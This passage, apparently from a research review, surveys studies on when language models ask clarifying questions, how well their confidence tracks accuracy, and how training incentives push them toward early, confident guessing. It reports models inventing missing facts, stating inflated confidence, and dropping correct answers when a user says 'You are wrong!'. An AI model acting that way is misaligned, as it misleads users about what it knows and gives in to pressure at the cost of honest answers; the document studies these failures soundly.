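No model scored above 62%. Qwen2.5-14B called about 70% of questions ambiguous whether they were or not, so its labels did not separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4.1 flagged about 434 of the ambiguous questions and 220 of the clear ones. A question it flagged had a 66% chance of being ambiguous, compared with 57.5% for a question picked at random, so it seems too strong to say that the model knows which questions are ambiguous.

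Some of the apparent false alarms might be real ambiguities that AmbigQA's annotators missed. That can't explain most of them, because GPT-4.1 also classified 52% of the rewritten versions as ambiguous, even though they were written to remove the ambiguity.

Models still recognise more ambiguous questions than they ask about, but the gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it flagged a question as ambiguous, a third of its requests would have been needless. The results with retrieved passages are better evidence of a gap. Given the passages, nine of the ten models became slightly better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, with balanced accuracy reaching 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful.

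A model can recognize that it is assuming something and still not ask about it. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. The agent set up problems in which a program works out where a mechanical part needs material, and it tagged the values it had assumed rather than found in the brief. When it was free to ask, it asked 45 questions on tasks whose briefs were already complete. A rule that allowed questions only about tagged values eliminated these, but it also led to three fewer correct outcomes because the agent did not ask about the values it had tagged. Requiring the agent to resolve every assumed value that affects the design before it finishes might fix this, but nobody has tested that, and it could bring back the needless questions.

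Newer models have the same tendency. Wen and colleagues tested three deep research agents, including one that used GPT-5.4. These agents run many searches and then write a long report with citations. The team removed details from complete queries or made those details vaguer, such as by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" (drugs such as ibuprofen) with "pain relievers". The agents often didn't recognise that something was missing, and when they did, they often carried on without asking. Their searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training.

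The reports met the original need less well, which is partly unavoidable, since no agent can satisfy a requirement it never received. More worryingly, the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a user who checks the sources will find them sound and may conclude that the report answers the question.

### How an early guess lasts through a conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models often fail to recover from a wrong guess, so the user can't always correct it in the next message. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, and split each into pieces. A language model playing the user then revealed at most one piece per message.

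In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will divide 60 by 20 and say three hours. The right answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

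Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, average performance fell from 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when the pieces came in separate messages. The team also reports a 39% loss, which is the average of the relative drops across models and tasks. The models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived as a list in one message, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs on an instruction got only somewhat worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

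Models seem to do much better when they wait before attempting a full answer. In programming and arithmetic, conversations scored an average of 30.9 when the first full attempt came in the first fifth of the exchange, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since some problems may both invite early answers and be harder. But the scoring favoured early attempts. According to the version that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, a conversation received the score of its best attempt, so a model that answered early had more chances. The simulated user also replied to clarifying questions with the relevant piece of information, so a model that asked could get what it needed.

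A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that the earlier exchange hurts performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the pieces of the instructions one at a time. It scored 77% when a final message repeated all the pieces, and 91% when it received them in one message with no earlier conversation. The model had the same information in the last two cases, so the 14-point difference must come from what was already in the conversation, including the model's own wrong attempts. Even correct programs from the split conversations contained traces of those attempts, and were 27% longer than correct programs from complete instructions. The team advises users whose conversation has gone wrong to put everything they have said into one message and start a new conversation.

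The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team reran the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss in accuracy had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer conversations than in single replies.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested still newer models on long dialogues, and the results varied greatly between models. After a user had revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one of the old values, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. Grok 4.5 retained the facts that a user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, but it recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats. The user had already mentioned the cat, so a clarifying question would not have helped.

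All these conversations were artificial. Shaikh and colleagues studied real ones from the WildChat and Bing Chat logs, using GPT-4o-mini to label what each message did. Models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users clarified in 6% of theirs. They describe models as three times less likely than humans to clarify, but this compares assistants with users, who have different roles. In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, the person also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns.

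Users restated a request or corrected a misunderstanding in up to 23% of their turns with models, compared with at most 7% when a person played the assistant. Models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking clarifying questions when they are needed matters more than asking them often.

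Misunderstandings in these logs tended to persist. In WildChat, 12% of first messages signalled a misunderstanding or restated a request. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of doing the same. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. This fits what Laban and colleagues found, although a difficult request would also cause repeated trouble even if the first failure had no effect on later ones.

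To test whether models ask questions at the right moments, Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a set of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from an opening message whether the user would later have to clarify, correct or follow up, then selected the clearest cases of each kind, along with messages that needed none of these. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded correctly to only 2% of the messages that called for a question, and correctly refrained from asking on 96% of the others. Adding an instruction to ask whenever the prediction called for it brought the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 54% correct overall, while no unmodified model exceeded 27%. The test somewhat favors this method, because a predictor of the same kind had selected the messages.

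### When a stated guess is better than a question

RIFTS counts a reply to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure if it contains no clarifying question, even if it lists the common causes and explains how to tell them apart. Many users would prefer that list to a question. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether assistants support their users' control over decisions, also treats asking as generally better than guessing or offering a range of information. Neither test shows that users are worse off when a model makes a good guess and states its assumption, which is what OpenAI usually advises its models to do.

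A clarifying question is also wasted if the model doesn't know the answer once the request is clear. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found that this happened often. Su and Cardie similarly found that GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 55% of the rewritten questions, which were no longer ambiguous. If a user wants to know who was in a film, asking "Which film?" doesn't help unless the model knows the cast. A model that lacks the facts can even ask about readings that don't exist, such as film adaptations that were never made, and leave the user more confused.

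When a request has only a few possible readings, the model can cover them all, as Saparina and Lapata propose. Their instructions allow up to five readings, which would be enough for a typical ambiguous question in Su and Cardie's sample. The model can answer "Who played Annie?" in one sentence with three names and three dates.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Every participant saw three replies, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. In one case, the assistant asked whether participants wanted to install the lock themselves and followed their answer, but proposed a two-week delivery when the brief required installation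 within one week.

The participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading each reply (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81 in the other group) and accepted more of the flawed replies unchanged (52% compared with 39%). They accepted more of the correct replies too (76% compared with 61%). The difference in acceptance between correct and flawed replies was almost the same in both groups, which suggests that the questions made people more accepting in general rather than worse at spotting errors. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because these participants received replies that matched their stated preferences, while the other group received options chosen at random.

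A comparison within the group that answered questions has fewer alternative explanations. These participants accepted 60% of the flawed replies when the error concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it concerned another part. After discussing the installation, for example, they may have considered it settled. The experiment did not include replies that stated an assumption instead of asking a question, so it cannot show whether such replies would have made people more careful.

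Answering with a stated guess is harder to justify when the assistant also takes actions. OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, warns of mistakes that are hard to reverse, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse. A guess is also harder to justify when the work will continue over many messages, because a full answer based on it stays in the conversation and can distort later answers. In experiments by Laban and colleagues, models did better when they discussed a problem or asked about it before writing a complete solution. Before writing a long program, a model might therefore do best to state its main assumptions in a line or two and let the user correct them.

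## What a model's confidence does and does not measure

A model that checks only doubtful assumptions needs some way to tell which ones are doubtful. Its confidence seems the obvious signal, and researchers measure it in three ways.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The model already computes these probabilities, but many companies don't reveal them. They are also much less informative when a model reasons before it answers, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the model has written that the answer should be C, it gives C a high probability even if its reasoning was weak.

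Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This works with any model, but it takes several times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time looks certain.

The third way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number. The model generates this number as text, and often rounds it as people do. When Michael and colleagues had models predict how long people would live, models without reasoning training stated a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for reasoning models. On the three models where the team could compare them, stated confidence was about as accurate as word probabilities, or slightly better.

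### Calibration error

If a model gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 right, its calibration error is 20 points, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. When the stated confidence varies, researchers usually group the answers by confidence, measure the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Without the grouping, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers and 50% in another 50, and gets 35 of each right, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, but each group is 20 points off.

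Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that states 70% on every answer and gets 70% right is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from that number which answers to check. AUROC measures how well a score separates two kinds of items, such as right and wrong answers. It is the probability that a random item of the first kind scores higher than a random item of the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

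Across six sets of questions, the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also find in people. In the lifespan task, the models' confidence can be compared with true probabilities from official life tables. When a guess had to fall within one year of a person's age at death, the models stated 34% confidence, but the true probability was about 10%. When it had to fall within 20 years, they stated 81%, but the true probability was 92%. Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty much better than the others. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also found larger gaps on hard tasks for all twelve models it tested. For its GPT model, the gap grew from 11 points on standard tasks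 to 37 on hard ones.

### A confident answer to an unsound question

These measures all concern whether an answer is right, assuming that the question's premise is true. A model asked what year Einstein published the theory of evolution could give "1859" a high probability, repeat it ten times out of ten and state that it is 95% sure. These results would describe how well the date fits the question. They would not measure p, the probability that Einstein published the theory, which determines whether the assumption is worth checking.

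An ambiguous request can make a model's confidence look too low. If a model is asked who played Annie on film and splits its probability evenly among the three actresses who did, it looks very unsure, although each name is right for one of the films.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) measures how far a model's confidence in an answer differs from a signal that the question can be answered at all. Wagner tested five small open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on SelfAware, a set of questions in which some have a definite answer and others, many of them philosophical, do not. For each question he recorded the probability the model assigned to its own words and the network's internal activity just before it began to answer. He then trained simple classifiers on each of these signals, some to predict whether an answer was right and others to predict whether the question was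 answerable.

Word probabilities were a fair guide to whether an answer was right, with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84, but a poor guide to whether the question was answerable. The smallest model was about as confident when it answered an unanswerable question as when it got an answerable one wrong. Internal activity separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly.

Much of that near-perfect result comes from the test set. SelfAware draws its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a classifier that used only the words of the question, without a language model, scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on 1,000 questions from CREPE, half of which have a false premise. All of them are real questions from one Reddit forum, so the two halves are much more alike.

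| Signal | AUROC for unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | AUROC for false premises (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Internal activity | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, word probabilities did little or no better than chance, and the models answered questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a mistaken premise helped somewhat with four of them (scores of 0.64 to 0.67) but gave misleading results with the fifth (0.43). One model gave sound questions an average probability of 93% of being sound, and faulty questions 84%. The internal signal fell to a moderate level but still did better than every measure Wagner took from the output. A simpler way of reading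 the same internal activity scored slightly higher, at 0.74 to 0.78.

The test may slightly understate how well word probabilities work. Wagner told the models to answer in a few words and cut them off after 24 tokens, but most questions on that forum call for an explanation. He also didn't measure agreement across repeated answers. Agreement would probably do no better when every answer assumes the same premise, but that is a guess. Larger models may also be better at assessing questions when asked to.

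### What a score of 0.7 allows

An AUROC of 0.7 means that the signal ranks a randomly chosen sound question above a randomly chosen faulty one 70% of the time. Wagner tried two ways of using such a signal.

One was a gate that let the model answer only if the signal indicated that the question was sound. It was set to let through at most 15% of the questions with false premises. On new questions it let through 7 to 9% of them, but it also blocked 73 to 91% of the sound questions, which is more refusals than most people would accept from an assistant.

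The other was to use the signal to choose when to tell the model to look for a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B never explicitly objected to a false premise when it was told only to answer. When the prompt told it to point out any false assumption, it objected to 74% of the false premises, but also to 57% of the sound questions. For example, it denied that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is an antibiotic. Wagner then gave this instruction only for the 35% of questions that were most doubtful according to the signal. The model objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions, compared with 26% and 20% when the same number of questions were chosen at random.

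The signal raised the precision of the objections from 56% to 75%, by the usual definition of precision as the share of objections that were justified. Wagner writes that it roughly tripled precision. Half the questions in this experiment had false premises, against about a quarter in CREPE as a whole. If the model objected to each kind of question at the same rate across CREPE, then out of 1,000 questions it would object to 105 of the 250 with false premises and to 105 sound ones. Half of its objections would be mistaken, compared with 70% if it always received the instruction. A justified objection can also contain a wrong correction. When Llama always received the instruction, an automatic check confirmed only 53% of its explicit objections to false premises, though the check missed some good ones.

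A signal of this quality is therefore better suited to triggering a quick check than a refusal. If the signal is a false alarm, the user only has to read an extra sentence stating the assumption, instead of losing the whole answer. Using the signal also requires access to the model's internals, which the developer has but most customers don't.

The two kinds of confidence work best together. In another test on SelfAware, Wagner limited how often a model could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could answer the rest wrongly. Within these limits, Llama could give 5 of its 16 correct answers when it used word probabilities alone, 12 when it also used the internal signal, and 13 when it used a single score combining the two. Sixteen answers are too few to show which way of combining the signals is better, but the difference between 5 and 12 suggests that word probabilities alone are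 not enough.

### Sure of an answer and quick to abandon it

Users who doubt an answer often ask the model whether it is sure. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested the effect of asking this. Four models answered 200 questions in mathematics and reasoning. The researchers then replied "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right.

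| Model | Correct at first | Correct after "Are you sure?" | Correct after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked if it was sure, GPT-5.2 dropped 72 correct answers and corrected only 6 wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed its answers after that question, but it dropped 93 of its 131 correct answers when told that it was wrong. The study didn't have the models answer again without a challenge, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. That variation can't explain why Claude changed far more answers when told it was wrong than when asked if it was sure.

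Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100. They added the number to the model's score if the answer was right and subtracted it if the answer was wrong. The total mostly reflects how many questions the model got right, although they treat it as a measure of calibration. Gemini 3 Pro had the best total, 13,795 points, but a model with the same accuracy that gave 100 every time would have scored 13,800. Llama's total of −1,785 isn't clear evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated model with its accuracy could score −1,971 by giving 36.5 on every question. The evidence about changed answers doesn't depend on these totals.

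Overconfidence and instability can occur in the same model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) showed this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then saw the question again with advice from a fictional second model, whose accuracy the prompt stated, and chose a final answer. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

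The model was more likely to keep its first answer when it could see it. Across all kinds of advice, it changed its answer in 13% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 33% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer, and its confidence ended up 21 points higher than the evidence justified. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model, so the presence of an answer in the text doesn't explain the effect by itself.

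The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it 37% sure, so it would switch. Advice that agreed with the model had almost exactly the right effect. Sycophancy therefore doesn't fully explain the result, because a model that merely went along with others should overvalue agreement too.

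The two biases partly offset each other. Gemma switched answers after opposing advice in 85% of cases when it couldn't see its first answer and in 39% when it could. In the visible condition, it ended up about 9 points too confident in its original answer, despite overreacting to the advice. Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases in GPT-4o. An ordinary chat resembles the visible condition because earlier replies stay in the conversation. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up most of its correct answers even though it could see them. Which bias is stronger seems to depend on the model and the kind of objection, and a flat contradiction from the user may influence a model more than advice from a program with a known error rate.

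When a model's answer relies on an unstated assumption, the model may defend that assumption more firmly because it has already used it. If the user objects, the model may drop the answer even when the assumption was right, so a change of answer after "Are you sure?" is weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Asking the question again in a new conversation removes the influence of both the first answer and the objection, but it won't expose a premise that the user repeats.

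### Whether newer models are better calibrated

The best recent models are well calibrated on some ordinary tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 even though it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models that beat it.

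In two studies, the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, closely matched its accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match anonymous pieces of writing to descriptions of the people who wrote them. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 25% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol stated 64% and was right 63% of the time. DeepSeek V4, another of the newer models in the study, showed no such improvement. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June were overconfident, by as much as 29 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points. But even among the July models, average confidence was at most 12 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, so a user still couldn't easily tell which answers to distrust.

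Prompting models to state their confidence carefully also seems to reduce accuracy less in newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models on judging whether texts were faithful to their sources. A prompt that improved their stated confidence made older models less accurate, but not the leading models released since 2025.

Models appear less well calibrated on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert questions, chosen because leading models failed them. The calibration error on this exam is mostly between 70 and 89 points for the weakest models, and between 20 and 57 for the ten best that have a figure. Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that always states 90% confidence is 85 points off when it gets 5% of the questions right, and 45 points off when it gets 45% right. Accuracy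 doesn't explain all of the difference, since two models that both answer about 46% of the questions correctly have errors of 20 and 51. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the best score on ConfidenceBench, had an error of 50 on *Humanity's Last Exam* in February 2026. Some of the measured error may come from faults in the exam, since an outside review in 2025 suggested that around 30% of its chemistry and biology answers could be wrong.

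None of this evidence shows whether newer models are calibrated on faulty questions. Scale Labs describes its exam questions as precise and unambiguous. ConfidenceBench comes closer because it includes unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The stronger models usually stated about 25% confidence on these, which is an honest way to mark a guess. But the kiosk exists and has a colour, so the question is sound and the model only lacks the information to answer it.

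Some results outside calibration suggest progress. GPT-5.6 Sol declined the authorship task in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer a writer's age or gender from an anonymous sample, while GPT-4o never declined. Twelve of those refusals came when the prompt gave the task an institutional setting, so the framing mattered as well as the question. Scale Labs also runs HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. Muse Wonder 1.0 has the best score, about 80, and GPT-6 Astra scores about 65. These results show what models do, but not how well they estimate the chance that a question is faulty. To measure that, a test would have to ask for the probability that the question is sound and the probability that the answer is right if the question is sound, and score the two separately.

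## How training encourages early commitment and how it can discourage it

Once a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by rewarding some replies more than others. Researchers have proposed several ways this could teach a model to answer too early or too confidently. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that scoring, the student should always guess. When the team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

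Clarifying questions also score zero under this kind of grading. Suppose a test includes the question "Who played Annie?" and accepts only the star of the 2014 film. A model that picks one of the three films at random scores a third of a point on average, while a model that asks which film the user means gets nothing.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented material. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess.

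The proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses k points, then an answer with probability p of being right earns p − (1−p)k points on average. This is more than zero when p is greater than k/(1+k). Setting k/(1+k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1−t), makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should say that it doesn't know. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2. This seems to be a slip, since a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above 67%.)

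Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. A single model could then do well at any threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds it. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model would do better on some tests and a bold one on others.

The paper supports this argument with proofs and a survey of tests, which show that there is an incentive to guess. It doesn't train models under different grading rules, so it doesn't show how much of models' behaviour the incentive explains. The penalty also works only if a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Wagner's models were about as confident on questions with false premises as on sound ones, so the penalty would not make them any more cautious about the false premises.

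Kalai and colleagues also leave ambiguity out of their definition of an error. In their example, a user who means landlines asks about phones, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nobody can identify that mistake from the question and the reply alone. Their argument therefore explains overconfidence better than it explains silent assumptions.

### Raters who see only one reply

Developers also train models on people's preferences, typically by having a rater read a conversation and choose the better of two possible next replies. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this discourages models from asking clarifying questions. A question improves only the model's following reply, which the rater never sees, so the question looks incomplete next to a full answer that guesses what the user meant.

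The idea that training encourages models to commit early is speculative, and there is little direct evidence for it. An example in *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) shows how it could happen. A user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. Another reply first asked what the user needed. The program got a higher automated helpfulness score when the score covered only that reply, but the question scored much higher when the score also covered the next few messages. This is only one example, and a language model judged the helpfulness.

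Zhang, Knox and Choi also tried a reward model, a model trained to predict which replies raters will prefer. Theirs was trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. They used it to pick the best of several clarifying questions, then trained three small models on its choices. One model improved clearly, one improved slightly and one got slightly worse. These results suggest that the reward model was poor at telling useful questions from useless ones, but they don't show that it preferred answers to questions.

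*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against this explanation. The team tested versions of the open model Tülu 3 saved after each stage of its training, and counted requests for clarification as a form of abstention. On questions that lacked necessary context, abstention fell sharply when the model learned to imitate example replies, before it had any training on preferences. At least in this model, then, the example replies seem to have caused much of the decline. On most other kinds of unanswerable question, abstention tended to rise through both stages. The team suspects that the examples contained too few questions with missing context.

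### Reward models that penalise hedging

Reward models may also favour a confident tone. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had reward models compare two copies of the same reply, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the reply was bad.

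More recent reward models have a similar bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on answers to questions about mathematics and general knowledge. Some answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", while others just gave the answer. Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five ranked plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They also ranked the right answer above a wrong one less often when the right answer was hedged, with an average drop of 22.6%.

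Reward models may have learned their bias against hedging from people. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data in which raters chose hedged replies 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The raters also slightly preferred plain replies to emphatic ones, so they seem to dislike hedging rather than like certainty.

Not all raters have this bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the ratings that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, gave to a set of replies about images. Among pairs of replies with similar lengths, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. This difference from other raters may depend on the kind of hedge. "The object appears to be a cup" describes an image cautiously, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't identify what might be wrong.

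None of these tests used the kind of hedge that matters most for unchecked assumptions, such as "provided you have never had a stomach ulcer". A hedge like this gives the user something specific to check, and raters may like it better than a general expression of doubt. If reward models penalise it anyway, training would discourage models from stating their assumptions, even though stating them is often the easiest way to deal with them.

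Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They recorded each model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged the difference, and removed that component before the model computed its score. The models then tended to prefer plain answers on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The team didn't show in these tests that a chat model trained with the corrected scores would hedge more sensibly.

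### Reasoning training and abstention

Training a model to reason may make it less likely to abstain from answering. Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 sets of questions, which include more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. For example, a model can't calculate how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. A good reply could ask for the weight, state the uncertainty or say that it doesn't know.

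The team compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained less often when they should have, with an average drop of 24%. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions from which the team had removed necessary information. On some of these, they invented the missing information and used it to reach an answer.

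Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions but didn't help it abstain, and on one set of problems it abstained less. Doubts that appeared in its written reasoning were often missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but their answers often don't.

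Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers. Tülu 3 supports this, because its abstention fell after a stage of that training. But the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, both now old, and increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. The automatic judge was also wrong on about 12% of a sample that people had labelled. Later tests with false premises don't show a general decline either, since Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning helped a little. Reasoning training can evidently reduce abstention, but this effect may be avoidable.

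A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models abstain when they should, without causing many more needless abstentions. The models were therefore able to abstain more often than they did by default.

### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

If raters undervalue clarifying questions because they don't see what follows, one remedy is to continue the conversation before judging it. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this with questions for which several people had supplied different correct answers. They treated each answer as what a different user wanted. For each question, a model wrote six possible clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated user replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave its final answer.

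The researchers scored each reply by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, either immediately from a direct answer or after responding to a clarifying question. Ties went to the direct answer. Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. Answering "Aileen Quinn" satisfies one of them. Asking "Which film do you mean?" satisfies all three if the model knows the casts. Asking "Do you mean a film or the stage musical?" doesn't separate the three films, so if the model then guesses, it still satisfies only one user, and the tie goes to the direct answer. The researchers then trained the model to make the higher-scoring replies more likely.

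The table shows F1 scores on AmbigQA, which compare the answers that users received with the answers they wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on single-reply preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

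Judging the model's questions by the final answers added 4 to 6 points over judging them by a single reply. But the simulated user may have made asking look too useful, because it had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained this answer, but other replies could still have included hints. This may be why asking also helped when the user's question was already clear, raising the Llama 2 score from 25 to 38.

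The models that could choose were poor at deciding when to ask. The Llama 2 version asked about 56% of the time, but its choices matched human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. A separate classifier reached 59.0%. The trained model was better at answering directly when a question was clear and it could give the right answer. It did so correctly 62% of the time, compared with 55% for random choices.

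### Rewards over several turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues extended this approach to longer tasks. Their method, CollabLLM, has another language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few messages after each possible reply. It scores the whole conversation for task success and engagement, and subtracts a penalty for length. The reply's reward is its average score over several continuations. A reply that asks a question can therefore receive a high reward if the conversation ends with a better program or document.

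The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and compared the result with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. On programming tasks, the trained model passed 13.0% of tests, compared with 9.3% for the original and 11.0% for the prompted version. On mathematics problems, it got 16.5% right, compared with 11.0% for the original and 12.5% for the prompted version. In a separate test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the assistants. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original, though some complained that it "asked me to repeat information I had already given it".

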